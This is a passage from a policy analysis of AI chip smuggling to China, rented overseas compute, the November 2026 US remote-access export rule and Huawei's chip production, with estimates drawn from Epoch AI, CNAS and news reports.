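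The missing chips may have been in storage or on their way to a data centre rather than smuggled. Nvidia told Bloomberg in December 2025 that it had since checked more warehouses and found missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips. Bloomberg's later findings, summarised in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), weaken this explanation. Of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia told the US government it had visited, two said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia's count of the chips that Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners was also 50,000 too low. If Nvidia did not know how many chips Megaspeed had bought, its assurance that they were all in place is weak evidence.

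The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), and Singapore's authorities are also investigating. No court has found that the company diverted any chips. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed says it cooperated with the inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a census of its GPUs. C4ADS describes a network of owners who may have ties to China, but Chinese ownership would not show that the chips went there.

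### Scaling up the known cases

Epoch AI estimates the total amount of smuggled compute in two ways. One begins with a list of alleged diversions from indictments and news reports, discounts the doubtful ones, and divides by a detection rate, meaning the share of smuggled chips that ever comes to public attention:

smuggled compute = alleged diversions × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate

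The list adds up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, both unresolved, account for 89% of that total, so the estimate depends heavily on how one interprets them. Without Megaspeed, the total would fall to 171,000. The only entry for which Epoch AI cites a plea deal involves 1,776 H100s.

Epoch AI's central estimate of the detection rate for chip smuggling is about 25%, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. The estimate is based partly on research into other crimes, which suggests that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch AI expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes their earlier shipments.

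Using this method alone, Epoch AI arrives at a median of about 530,000 H100e. With a detection rate of 25%, that implies that roughly 132,000 of the 282,000 H100e on the list really reached China. The table shows what happens if this amount stays fixed and only the detection rate changes:

| Detection rate | Total if every allegation is true (H100e) | Total after discounting the allegations (H100e) |
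|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 530,000 |
| 50% | 560,000 | 260,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 165,000 |

The estimated total is eight times larger at a detection rate of 10% than at 80%, and no direct evidence shows which rate is closer to the truth. Epoch AI says it is "almost certain" that the total exceeds 300,000 H100 equivalents. That is too confident if based only on the evidence from diversions, which gives a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, there is about a one in five chance that the total is below 300,000.

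Using a single detection rate for schemes of every size is also questionable. A 25% rate implies three undetected chips for every detected one, which would require either several more schemes as large as Supermicro's or a great many small ones. Large schemes leave more paperwork, involve more people and attract more reporters, so investigators probably find a larger share of them. If the two known large schemes were the only ones, and investigators had found a quarter of the small ones, the total would be 372,000 H100e instead of 1.1 million, assuming every allegation is true. But the Supermicro scheme ran for more than two years before anyone was charged, so others could still be running.

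### Counting the sellers in China

Epoch AI's other method starts from the Chinese market:

smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that go through sellers

The last term corrects for buyers that arrange their own smuggling and never deal with a broker. Epoch AI puts the share that goes through sellers at 82%, with a range of 57% to 96%. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips:

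75 × 1,565 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

The largest source of uncertainty in this method is the range for chips per seller, whose upper end is almost 60 times its lower end. A few very large sellers can also handle more chips than all the others combined, and journalists may easily miss the large ones or count the same chips twice as they pass between brokers.

For 2025, Epoch AI widens its range for the number of sellers and allows for much larger sellers between April and July, when the US government had blocked the H20. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips entered China in those months, including about $400 million through one seller. Buyers most wanted Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip.

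Counting sellers gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines the two methods by repeatedly drawing a possible total from each and averaging the pair, with more weight on the diversion cases. The result is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined range is narrower because the two methods rarely produce very high draws at the same time.

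This narrowing is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent, but the methods share some evidence. Five of the smaller cases appear in both lists, and some of the servers on sale in mid-2025 may have come from the Supermicro scheme. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than the published range.

### How the estimates compare

CNAS and ChinaTalk have made similar estimates, which Epoch AI sets beside its own:

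| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | | 169,000 |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 | | 159,000 |
| 2025, chips | | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100e | | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years, H100e | | 452,000 | 663,000 |
| 90% range for both years, H100e | | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

ChinaTalk's total for both years includes the CNAS estimate for 2024. The single-year figures don't add up exactly to the totals because they are medians of skewed distributions.

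The estimates differ more on which kinds of chips were smuggled than on how many. Epoch AI thinks about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed about 67%, with the rest being older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes about half were Blackwells. Each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the share of Blackwells greatly affects the total. Epoch AI's assumption is better supported, because both the indictment and the Financial Times describe large numbers of Blackwells on their way to China or already there.

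The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of them draw on the third. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its method for counting sellers from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical seller handles, all three are wrong in the same direction.

Even so, the estimates are good enough to show that smuggling has mattered. Legal imports and Chinese factories had supplied about 1.2 million H100e by the end of 2025. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100e raises the total by a factor of 1.55, which under the delay formula is equivalent to almost six months of growth at 2.5× per year. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's range would give about three months and about 11 months. These figures apply to the country as a whole, and a developer gains nothing from chips spread among many other companies.

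Most of the orders in the news reports were far too small for frontier training. One of the larger ones, 2,400 H100s for $120 million, went to an electrical appliance company. A developer with only those chips would need about 27 years to repeat the GPT-6 Astra run. Chips smuggled in such quantities are more useful for experiments, serving users and training smaller models. Only schemes as large as the one in the Supermicro indictment could supply a frontier cluster, and they are the easiest to discover.

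### Customs records that do not match

Trade statistics offer a separate check, because the exporting and importing countries both record each shipment. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, because a smuggler in Malaysia has a strong reason to hide that servers are going to China, while a Chinese importer breaks no Chinese law by declaring them.

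Mismatches between two countries' trade records can also have innocent explanations. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they believe the goods are going. If a factory in Malaysia sends a server to a warehouse in Singapore or Hong Kong and the owner later sells it to a company in Shenzhen, China will record an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia won't record an export to China. Malaysia may also leave out goods that only pass through its free-trade zones. The two customs agencies can also classify the same machine differently, for example one as a server and the other as computer parts.

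Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, but this explains very little of the gap. Even if freight and insurance added 10%, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would rise to only $0.66 billion.

A machine listed as a "server" in customs records does not necessarily contain restricted chips. China legally imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s. If a fifth of those chips were sold in servers assembled in Malaysia, they would account for nearly all of the $3.8 billion.

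If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers, it would represent about 180,000 H100e at the prices in the Supermicro case ($2.5 billion for 141,000 H100e), or 90,000 to 120,000 at black-market prices one and a half to two times as high. Either amount is well within Epoch AI's total. But the gap would be about as large if smuggling were rare and most of the servers were legal machines that went through Singapore, so it adds only modest support to the estimates. Nor is it an upper limit on smuggling, since smugglers also use other countries and may give false descriptions to customs on both sides.

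### What smuggled chips cost

Black-market prices show how badly buyers want chips that they can't get legally. Epoch AI says that resale prices can be one and a half to two times what the server maker charges. Three large orders from news reports in 2024 allow a closer look:

| Order | Black-market price | Price per chip | Server maker's price per chip, according to Epoch AI | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
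| About 2,000 chips | $103 million | $51,500 | $25,000 | 106% |
| 2,400 chips | $120 million | $50,000 | not given | |
| 4,800 chips | $230 million | $47,900 | $37,500 | 28% |

The buyers paid nearly the same price per chip in all three cases. The premiums look very different because Epoch AI measures them against different ordinary prices. A price of $25,000 is about right for an H100 alone, but $37,500 is more realistic for a chip with its share of the server. Measured against $37,500, all three premiums fall between 28% and 37%.

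In the delay formula, a 30% premium delays a developer with a fixed budget by about three and a half months at 2.5× annual growth, and a 100% premium delays it by nine months. Part of the premium pays smugglers for their effort and risk. The rest comes from buyers competing for a limited number of chips.

A premium of about 30% suggests that chips were not extremely scarce in China in 2024, at least for buyers who wanted a few thousand. Rental prices also suggest this. CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Chinese companies could still buy H20s legally then, and many had recently stocked up on other Nvidia chips.

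By the end of October 2026, chips had become much scarcer, and the asking price of an H200 server in mainland China had roughly tripled in a year. The worldwide shortage can't explain most of that increase, since the general price of renting a GPU rose by only about 30% in 2026. Beijing's limits on H200 purchases are one likely cause. Stricter enforcement may be another, because the arrests in the Supermicro case and the investigation of Megaspeed threatened two possible sources of chips. It isn't possible to tell from prices alone how much each contributed.

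High prices also attract smugglers. If a $300,000 server sells for $400,000 in China, a broker has $100,000 for transport, bribes and profit, compared with $600,000 if it sells for $900,000. Successful enforcement raises prices and so makes each remaining shipment more profitable, which means the government has to keep raising the risk of punishment to hold smuggling at the same level.

### Enforcement

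The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) investigates violations of US export controls, along with the FBI and the Justice Department. In June 2025, CNAS put the bureau's budget at $191 million a year, of which about $55 million went to enforcement. The White House had asked Congress to raise the budget to $313 million. The same officials also enforce the controls on Russia, which the government greatly expanded in 2022. CNAS estimates that smugglers probably made a profit of $140 million on three of the cases in the news. One Chinese buyer paid about $122 million for 2,400 smuggled H100s.

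Political interference, as well as a lack of money, may have limited enforcement. Former officials accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies of interfering with investigations into Nvidia chip smuggling in 2025, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026). Dozens of investigations almost stopped, and staff began passing cases to the FBI, according to an extract in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). These accusations come from former employees, some of whom also describe Lutnick's time in office as chaotic. A White House spokesperson said the administration had always held that the most advanced chips must not go to "Chinese shell companies". A Senate committee expects to question Lutnick on 17 December.

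Prosecutions have become more common. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counts four federal cases since 2025 that follow much the same pattern of shell companies and false paperwork. Conspiracy to violate export controls carries up to 20 years in prison, and CNAS calculates that several of the cases reported in 2024 could each have led to fines of more than $200 million. Singapore also charged three men with fraud in early 2025 over servers worth $390 million.

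Arrests limit Chinese compute by stopping later shipments and deterring other smugglers, but they can't recover chips that have already been delivered. According to the indictment, the Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, almost two and a half years before the arrests. A leading chip remains useful for frontier training for about four years, so a Chinese developer that received B200s in May 2025 could use them until about 2029.

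BIS has a better chance of stopping a shipment if the exporter needs a licence. The November 2026 rule requires one for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil; BIS cited the risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster. Before a little-known company in Malaysia receives 10,000 GPUs, officials will now be able to ask why it needs them.

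This should make large schemes harder, but India is not among the five countries, even though C4ADS traced some diverted shipments through it. A company that deceives its supplier with false documents can also try to deceive a licensing officer, and an agency that already struggles to investigate past sales must now review many more new ones. The exemption could also be a weakness. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that CBS News found some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. This does not show that the chips went to China, but a US address is poor evidence of who will use them.

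### Nvidia's checks on its customers

The government has so few investigators that it depends on Nvidia and the server makers to know who their customers are. The quality of Nvidia's checks became a political scandal in autumn 2026 because of Megaspeed, partly because Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. Some US officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang returned as chief executive in late November after a brief absence and testified to Congress in early December.

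The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026) reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, told two House committees that the company had found no red flags when it approved Megaspeed as a customer about three years earlier. Megaspeed had no reported revenue at the time, and its ownership had passed to an apparent shell company only days before. A lack of revenue is normal for a new cloud company that has yet to buy its chips, but such a recent and opaque change of ownership should have prompted further questions, especially once the orders reached billions of dollars.

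Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. Teter testified that he decided to do so because Megaspeed had refused to let Nvidia inspect its sites in Malaysia, and that Nvidia did not tell the US government. But according to Bloomberg's source, he had told a White House official that the reason was bad publicity about the executive. Teter also said he told Huang "right away", while Huang testified that he was not immediately aware of the ban.

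The ban also doesn't seem to have worked. In November 2025, five months after it began, Megaspeed brought more than 17,500 GB300 chips into Malaysia for roughly $787 million, according to trade records that Stanciuc cites. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacements, but $787 million seems too much for those alone. The chips may have come from a server maker, which would mean that Nvidia's partners were able to supply a customer that Nvidia itself had banned.

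A group of 15 former officials and policy experts has asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia "deliberately blinded itself" to violations, according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). The department has already subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, not as the subject of the investigation, sources told ABC News (*Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe*, 2026). A department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

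Nvidia says it obeyed the law and can't see everything that happens after a sale. It sells many of its chips to server makers, whose own customers may rent them out. Huang told senators he believed smuggling was happening further down this chain. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer that it thought would divert them. He also announced a chief compliance officer, a new head of global intelligence and a board committee on export controls. Nvidia has begun to offer software that helps locate its chips, though Huang said some customers and countries might not accept it.

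This defence addresses only the accusation that Nvidia knowingly supplied smugglers, which no public evidence proves. It leaves open the complaint that Nvidia asked too few questions, because a company that doesn't look for diversion can honestly say it never believed a customer was diverting chips. Teter compared Nvidia to Toyota, whose pickup trucks have ended up with the militant group ISIS. But Toyota sells millions of trucks to millions of people, while Nvidia was selling billions of dollars' worth of hardware to a single company with a handful of data centres, and could have made regular inspections a condition of sale.

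Stricter checks would also cost Nvidia little at present. It has more orders than chips, so it can refuse a suspicious-looking customer and sell the same chips to another. When the shortage ends, each refusal will mean a lost sale, so Nvidia will have less incentive to be careful.

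## Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese developer that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in another country, and until November 2026 this was usually legal. A foreign operator bought the chips, installed them in a data centre in Malaysia or Norway, and sold time on them over a network. The chips never went to China, so the developer didn't need an export licence or smuggled chips.

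### Why controls on shipping didn't reach renters

US export controls apply when someone hands over a chip, a server, software code or technical information. A customer who rents computing power receives none of these. The customer sends a program and training data to the data centre and downloads the result. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's briefing, traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that its rules did not cover the supply of computing capacity through the cloud. BIS confirmed this view in 2014, years before anyone rented a data centre to train a large language model.

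Training produces a file of parameters, which is easy to send home. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under 40 minutes.

Tan (2026) points out in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that BIS could have reached renters indirectly by attaching conditions to its chip licences. BIS never did so, and a non-Chinese operator in Malaysia or Norway generally needed no licence to which it could have attached them.

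### Training abroad, serving users at home

Training models abroad and running them in China has become a common compromise among Chinese AI companies, according to *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article in the Chinese business magazine *Caijing*.

Training works well in a distant data centre because no user is waiting for an answer. A developer can send 100 terabytes of text over a 10-gigabit line in about a day, and the training run then takes weeks or months. The chips have to exchange results constantly, but only with other chips in the same data centre.

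Serving Chinese users from abroad is harder, mainly for legal reasons. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a reprint of a Financial Times report, explains that Chinese technology companies cannot legally move private data out of the country. A company that customises a model with a local client's data must therefore do that training in China too. Distance adds little delay. A signal takes about 26 milliseconds to travel through optical fibre from Shenzhen to Johor, in southern Malaysia, and back, which is only slightly longer than an H100 takes to read its memory once.

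Chinese chips are also weaker at training than at inference, so renting makes up for the shortage that matters most for frontier models.

Users outside China are easier to serve from abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance serve foreign customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Moonshot reportedly approached European data centres mainly about inference but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware (*Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*).

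Renting has drawbacks even for training. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* lists limited allocations, queues and less freedom to customise the system. DeepSeek was an exception to the move abroad in 2025. It trained in China, where it had built up a large cluster of Nvidia chips before the bans.

### Buying through a subsidiary

A Chinese company can also try to own chips abroad. Suppose ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore orders 10,000 Blackwell chips for a data centre in Johor. The exporter needs a licence, because the requirement depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on 31 May 2026, that this had been the law since 17 November 2023.

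Some companies asked whether the older requirement for the most powerful chips had survived, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved it into the worldwide licensing scheme that BIS later declined to enforce. BIS confirmed in the guidance that the requirement still applied. It allowed data centre operators acting in good faith to keep using the chips they already had. A legal briefing on Mondaq noted that BIS had also pointed exporters to its procedure for reporting their own violations, which may mean that it plans to look more closely at past sales.

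Until November 2026, ByteDance's subsidiary therefore needed a licence to receive 10,000 chips, but a Malaysian operator could buy the same chips without one and lease them all to ByteDance, which could train the same model on leased chips as on its own.

### Who was renting, and how much

The Financial Times, citing two people with direct knowledge, reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. These people said training abroad had increased steadily since April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20. The restriction probably led some developers to switch from a weak chip in China to a much better one in Malaysia.

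Tan cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train systems for finance and science. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips. That is $80,000 per chip, close to the cost of building data centre capacity for one Blackwell (about $76,000), so a single Chinese customer can pay for an operator's whole cluster.

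Johor has grown especially fast. Contracted data centre capacity there rose from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to research cited by Caijing. At 2 kilowatts per chip, that would be enough to power more than a million Blackwells. The real number is certainly lower, because the total includes ordinary cloud computing and probably some unfinished buildings.

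Nobody has a good count of the chips that Chinese companies rent. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure is the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, minus chips sold to China, chips at companies that don't rent them out, and chips that American frontier developers use. It assumes that Chinese companies rent all the remaining chips, which is unrealistic during a shortage. The lower figure comes from reported rentals, and King thinks the true number is probably close to it. ChinaTalk estimates about 1 million.

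Renting supplied at least as much compute as smuggling and was better suited to frontier training. Smuggled servers often reach buyers a few hundred at a time, whereas Tencent rented 15,000 chips under one contract. Renters could also use Blackwells, which are better than the H200s that licensed buyers could get. The United States reportedly capped H200 purchases at 75,000 chips per customer but did not limit Blackwell rentals.

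In the most prominent accusation, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House's science and technology office, wrote on X on 22 July 2026 that Moonshot had trained its model on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand to get around US export controls. He also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which here means training a model on the outputs of Anthropic's best model. China's foreign ministry replied the next day that the country's AI progress came from self-reliance and openness to cooperation, and that it opposed politicising trade and technology. The reply, as Caijing reports it, did not address the chips in Thailand.

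Even if Kratsios is right about the chips, Moonshot may not have broken the law. According to Caijing, a Chinese renter would have faced penalties at the time if it was on a US blacklist, hid its identity from the operator, or moved the chips to China. A few thousand GB300s would be useful for experiments and the later stages of training, but K3's main training run may have needed many more.

In August, BIS enforcement officials began a review of how Chinese companies get access to Nvidia chips abroad. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* reports that the officials were listing the countries where smugglers operated and, separately, the countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement agency because most of this remote use was legal.

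### The rule of November 2026

Remote access to AI chips came under export controls on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the new rule should stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. It also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. One specialist quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never seen that happen with a BIS rule.

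The rule still regulates the movement of chips rather than the rental itself. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies worldwide. According to Morrison Foerster, it also applies when an operator uses chips it already has for this purpose, even if it wasn't part of the original sale.

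The threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 758 H100s or 300 Blackwells. Four of Nvidia's 72-Blackwell racks would just fit under it. The table compares the threshold with known rentals and the cluster that trained GPT-6 Astra, assuming 40% utilisation and 8-bit numbers.

| Cluster | H100e | Multiple of the threshold | Time to repeat the GPT-6 Astra run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 758 | 1 | more than 80 years |
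| INF Tech in Indonesia | 5,750 | 8 | 11 years |
| Tencent's Japanese supplier | 37,500 | 50 | 20 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 250,000 | 330 | 3 months |

The threshold is so low that BIS could underestimate a frontier cluster's capacity a hundredfold and still find it above the threshold. The drawback is that the rule also covers a great deal of ordinary commercial work. A site at the limit could still repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months, but V3 dates from 2024, and runs of that size are no longer at the frontier.

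Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one risk losing access to future exports. This is very short notice, since many Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years, according to Tan.

The rule separately requires a licence for chips bound for Malaysia and four other countries, regardless of who will rent them. An operator in Johor will have to explain its plans before it gets new chips, while one in Norway needs a licence only if it will provide significant compute to Chinese companies. American companies are exempt from the five-country requirement but not from the restriction on serving Chinese customers.

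### Ways around the rule

The simplest way to evade the limit would be to rent a little from many operators. BIS expected this and counts linked data centres together if they share resources, balance work and replicate data as a single whole. A developer would need about 330 unlinked sites, each just under the limit, to match the size of GPT-6 Astra's cluster. These sites would exchange results far too slowly for one large training run. Small experiments and most inference, including the many attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning, don't have this problem. A developer that split its work this way could therefore continue a good part of its research, but probably not its largest runs.

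Hiding the customer is more promising. Tan notes that a Chinese company can rent through an anonymous shell company and hide its location with a virtual private network. The licence requirement depends on what the seller knows, and a seller several steps away from the final user may know very little. BIS has tried to limit this problem by covering compute provided "to or for" a Chinese company, so using a Malaysian intermediary doesn't make the rental legal, though it does make it harder to detect. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation over missing chips, shows how complicated these relationships can be. An Alibaba subsidiary financed a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed, according to filings described in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Financing the company doesn't make the subsidiary its parent, and the filings don't show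 who used the chips.

Tenants have a harder time concealing who they are as the cluster grows. A tenant renting 100,000 Blackwells uses about 200 megawatts and pays billions of dollars, and very few unknown companies have a plausible reason to do that. A tenant with 2,000 chips can more easily pass for a startup.

Companies could also misuse the exemption for recommendation systems, which still lets online shops and social media companies rent chips abroad to decide what to show their users. ByteDance and Alibaba both have large businesses of this kind, and the chips that run a recommendation system can also train a language model. Cloud companies could tell the difference by monitoring what their customers run, but they generally say they don't monitor it, partly to protect customers' privacy.

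Export controls are hardest to enforce against operators that need nothing more from the United States. If an operator has already filled its building with Blackwells and leased them to a Chinese company, BIS can declare the arrangement illegal but can't switch off the chips. Its main threat is to deny the operator later generations of chips. This should work on a company that wants to expand, since Chinese alternatives are scarce, but it will work less well on one that was set up for a single Chinese tenant and plans to close or sell the site in four years. Washington can also pressure the host country. Stan reports that possible penalties for governments that tolerate evasion include import restrictions and new licence rules.

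The agency responsible for enforcement already struggles to police hardware exports. But a rented cluster is in some ways easier to police than a smuggled one, because it stays in one place, uses a conspicuous amount of electricity, and requires the tenant to keep paying. An investigator who discovers a rental after a year can still cut off access, but can't recover chips that have been smuggled into China.

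Data centres inside the United States appear to be another gap. Selling a chip to an American company at home is not an export, so export rules don't easily cover later rentals of that chip. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably rent chips in the US but prefer other countries, because US intelligence agencies can collect information more easily at home. With foreign sites closing, some may accept that risk.

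### The first reactions

The market began to tighten before the rule appeared. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. If the quota applies to capacity, an operator that had leased all its chips to Chinese companies would have to lease just over half of them to other customers.

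Three days later, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve Nvidia chips abroad because they expected the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and Megaspeed to bring new restrictions. A large Chinese cloud company had discussed reserving capacity, and smaller developers were considering approaching operators in Southeast Asia. BIS released the rule within days. Companies that had stockpiled H20s kept them after the ban, but a reservation abroad is of little use if the operator can't get a licence to honour it.

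By late November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* was describing pressure from both US government chip restrictions and American developers' clampdown on distillation. The rule had been in force for only a few days, and BIS had not yet shown how freely it would grant licences. Operators probably have less to fear than their Chinese tenants. While compute is scarce, Western developers will pay well for capacity at short notice, so an operator that loses Tencent should be able to replace it. Operators in places with poor connections, or with contracts that tie them to one tenant, could still lose a lot of money.

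The delay for a Chinese developer depends on how much of its compute was abroad. At 2.5× annual growth, losing a third of its compute without being able to replace it causes a delay of about five months, and losing four fifths causes a delay of 21 months. Tan believes that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips, so the loss for those models could be much closer to four fifths than to a third.

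### Did renting leave Washington with more leverage?

Some opponents of restrictions argued that the United States was better off letting Chinese companies rent chips than selling them any. An exported chip remains useful for years whatever the US government does later, but the government can end rentals within months if Chinese AI becomes more threatening, leaving the developers with no hardware. In the meantime, American companies earn money and Chinese developers have less reason to switch to Huawei. Renting could also help US intelligence agencies, which have legal authority to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad.

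If a Chinese company is going to use 15,000 Blackwells either way, Washington should prefer them to be in Japan rather than China. But this is a weaker argument for leaving renting unrestricted, because threatening to cut off compute doesn't take back the models already trained with it. Every month of delay gave Chinese developers better parameters and more experience, which they keep. The intelligence benefit to the United States was also limited, since Chinese companies mostly rented outside the country, apparently to avoid American surveillance.

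Renting also weakened Washington's use of chip licences as a bargaining tool, for example in its dispute with Beijing over rare earths. A licence for an H200 is a poor concession to a company that can rent a more powerful Blackwell in Johor. Now that renting requires approval too, the H200 should be worth more to Chinese companies, although Beijing's own limits on purchases may reduce the effect.

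Opponents were right that a cut-off works fully only once, because Chinese companies will now have a stronger reason to train on domestic chips and are unlikely to depend on rented ones to the same extent again. Beijing could also retaliate. When the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned Chinese subsidiaries in 2025, China, which makes 93% of the world's rare-earth magnets, responded with sweeping restrictions on rare earths. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year.

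### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to restricted chips much as it controls their export. Cloud companies would have to check who their users are, and BIS could impose civil and criminal penalties on those that broke the rules. The Act would also cover data centres in the United States. It would not ban any rental by itself, because BIS would still have to write the regulations.

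The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Sponsors of the Senate version include the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Ron Wyden, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. An earlier bill passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the legislation but argues that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly.

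The November rule makes the Act less urgent but not redundant. BIS based the rule on its power over chips, and Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. An explicit law would be harder to challenge in court and harder for a later administration to abandon. By mid-November the Senate had not acted on the bill, which will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

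## Chinese-made chips as a substitute

A Chinese developer that can't buy, smuggle or rent enough Nvidia chips can still use Chinese-made ones. Huawei supplies about 80% of the compute from these chips, according to Epoch AI. Huawei has been able to design good AI chips for years. Its 2019 Ascend 910A was, on paper, twice as fast as Nvidia's V100. But TSMC manufactured the 910A, and the United States later cut Huawei off from TSMC, according to former National Security Council official Chris McGuire in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. To replace Nvidia, Huawei now needs Chinese factories for processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), plants that can package the two together, and software that developers are willing to use.

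### Processors and yield

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's processors. Export controls keep SMIC from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so it uses older deep ultraviolet machines, which print coarser lines. To get finer features, SMIC splits the pattern for one layer across several exposures. Each exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the others, which lowers output and raises costs. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to stay about twice as dense through 2030.

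SMIC also loses more of what it makes. Yield is the share of dies that work. Defects land more or less at random on a wafer, the disc of silicon that a factory cuts into dies, so a large die is more likely to contain one:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip with an assumed yield of 70%, which implies about 0.0026 defects per mm². The table applies this defect rate to Huawei's AI chips, each of which needs two good dies. It assumes a standard 300 mm wafer and ignores waste at the edges.

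| Chip | Area of each die | Yield | Good dies per wafer | Chips per wafer | H100e per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C (2025) | 665 mm² | 18% | 19 | 9 | 7 |
| Ascend 950 (2026) | 400 mm² | 35% | 62 | 31 | 16 |

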